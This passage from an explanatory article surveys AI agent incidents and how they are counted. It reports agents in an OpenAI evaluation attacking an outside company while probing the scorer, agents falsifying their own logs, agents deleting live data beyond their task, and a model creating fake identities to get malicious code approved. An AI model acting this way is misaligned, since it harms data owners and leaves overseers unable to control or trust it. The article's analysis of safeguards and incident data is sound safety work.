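OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. It said its models had been trying to retrieve the answers to a test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the scoring software worked. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use didn't let anyone in. They had already worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

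The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, so a clear task description didn't stop them, just as the prompt hadn't at PocketOS. Stricter isolation would have kept the agents from working together and from reaching an outside company. Removing the impossible tasks would have removed much of the reason to cheat. Letting agents report that a task seems impossible might also have helped. That option made GPT-5 cheat much less in *ImpossibleBench*, though the test didn't involve agents that could recruit one another.

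The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free model access to analyse the messages and some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript. There was far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified parts of its own record, always on a small scale. Investigators therefore need logs that the agents can't alter.

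The investigation was partly independent. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's later discovery that agents had also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators acknowledge considering how their choices might affect other companies' willingness to invite outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

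Other developers soon disclosed similar failures. TechTarget lists three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which went undetected for months. Meta reported that a model had breached an outside company during a security test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had created fake identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. These disclosures came within about two weeks of OpenAI's, but the incidents may not have happened so close together. Companies may have searched their records more carefully after one of them made the problem public.

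### What turned mistakes into losses

In each of the deletions below, the agent could delete more than its task required. Whether the owner recovered the data depended mostly on whether a copy survived elsewhere.

| Case | Authority beyond the task | Surviving copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change live data while under orders not to | Replit's rollback | Restored |
| PocketOS | Delete anything the domain token could reach | Railway's offsite backups | Restored two days later |
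| Stock-options software | Delete live files during a test job | No remote copy | File history lost |
| Baude's notes | Delete documents during a renumbering job | Dropbox's earlier versions | Restored |
| Mythic Society | Delete files across the whole computer | None for about 15% of the records | Permanent loss |

PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted its data deleted them too. The copies used to restore the data belonged to Railway, and Crane didn't know they existed. PocketOS could not have counted the deletion as reversible by Waghmare and Sufi's standard, because it needed another company's help to undo it. An operator should therefore try restoring its data before giving an agent the power to delete it.

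A test environment is safe only if no credential, link or network connection leads out of it. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment but picked up a token that worked on the live system. The agent that deleted 48,000 files was rebuilding a testing environment that had links to live files. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company from inside an evaluation.

The agents acted so quickly that people had little chance to intervene. In the stock-options case, the agent deleted about 470 files per second. At PocketOS, a single request did all the damage, so a person watching could have stopped it only before the agent sent it. The Mythic Society's director interrupted the deletion, but only after it had destroyed years of work. The attack on Hugging Face took longer, but the agents produced messages faster than people could have read them.

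Delaying an action's final effect gives people time to intervene, even when the agent acts quickly. Railway's delayed deletion does this without requiring anyone to approve each request. The shop could similarly hold every refund for a day before sending the money. An audit could then find and cancel a suspicious batch, whether it came from a mistake or from hidden text in a receipt. Customers would wait a day longer, but the delay would cost the shop less than having an employee approve each payment. It only helps if someone checks the refunds before the day ends.

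### How incidents get into collections

Some widely reported incidents may not have involved an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, although the article also says that the broadcaster, TV4, had blamed human error. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found no AI involvement. The newspaper's sources could still be right, but nobody has published evidence for their version, so the case shouldn't be counted as a confirmed incident.

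Details of real incidents also change in the retelling. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib at one point calls Cursor Railway's product, but it belongs to neither company. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, but it used a Railway token. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss", though Railway had restored the data the day before the entry's date.

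The largest recent collection is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), which draws on 7,246 public records from incident databases, research, the press and online discussions, dated September 2023 to May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they call verified, including 188 in which AI systems harmed an organisation without any attacker. Cyera, which published the study, sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in a high count.

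The published figures are inconsistent. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Three incidents involve runaway bills of exactly $47,000 each, so the collection may include the same story three times. Some cases don't involve language model agents, such as self-driving taxis that froze and stranded their passengers. Others come from a single user's complaint on GitHub. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, which contradicts both Railway and Crane.

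The collection is still useful for finding cases to investigate, and its categories give some idea of the range of harm, from deleted files to agents that invented records. But it can't show how common each kind of harm is, because some kinds are less likely to be noticed and reported. It contains 65 cases of deletion and 23 classed as "silent integrity failure", such as fabricated data that looks genuine. If people noticed and reported one deletion in ten but only one silent failure in a thousand, the true numbers would be 650 deletions and 23,000 silent failures. Small errors, such as a wrong refund of $54.04, are even less likely to make the news.

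A rise in reports cannot show that agents are becoming more dangerous. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, which they link to companies adopting programming agents. If the number of runs grew tenfold while reported incidents grew fivefold, the number of reported incidents per run would have halved. Journalists and victims may also have become more likely to blame an agent after the first famous cases.

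Surveys avoid some of these problems because they can include incidents that were never made public. In a survey the Cloud Security Alliance conducted for Zenity, another company that sells agent security, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. This is a share of organisations, and the rate per run depends on how many runs each one made. If every organisation made 10,000 independent runs a year, a 47% chance of at least one incident would imply about one incident per 16,000 runs. With 10 million runs each, the rate would be about one per 16 million.

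METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs would reduce the dependence on headlines and angry posts. To calculate an incident rate, companies would also have to publish how many runs their agents made, what the agents were allowed to do, and how the companies checked runs with no reported incident for unnoticed harm.
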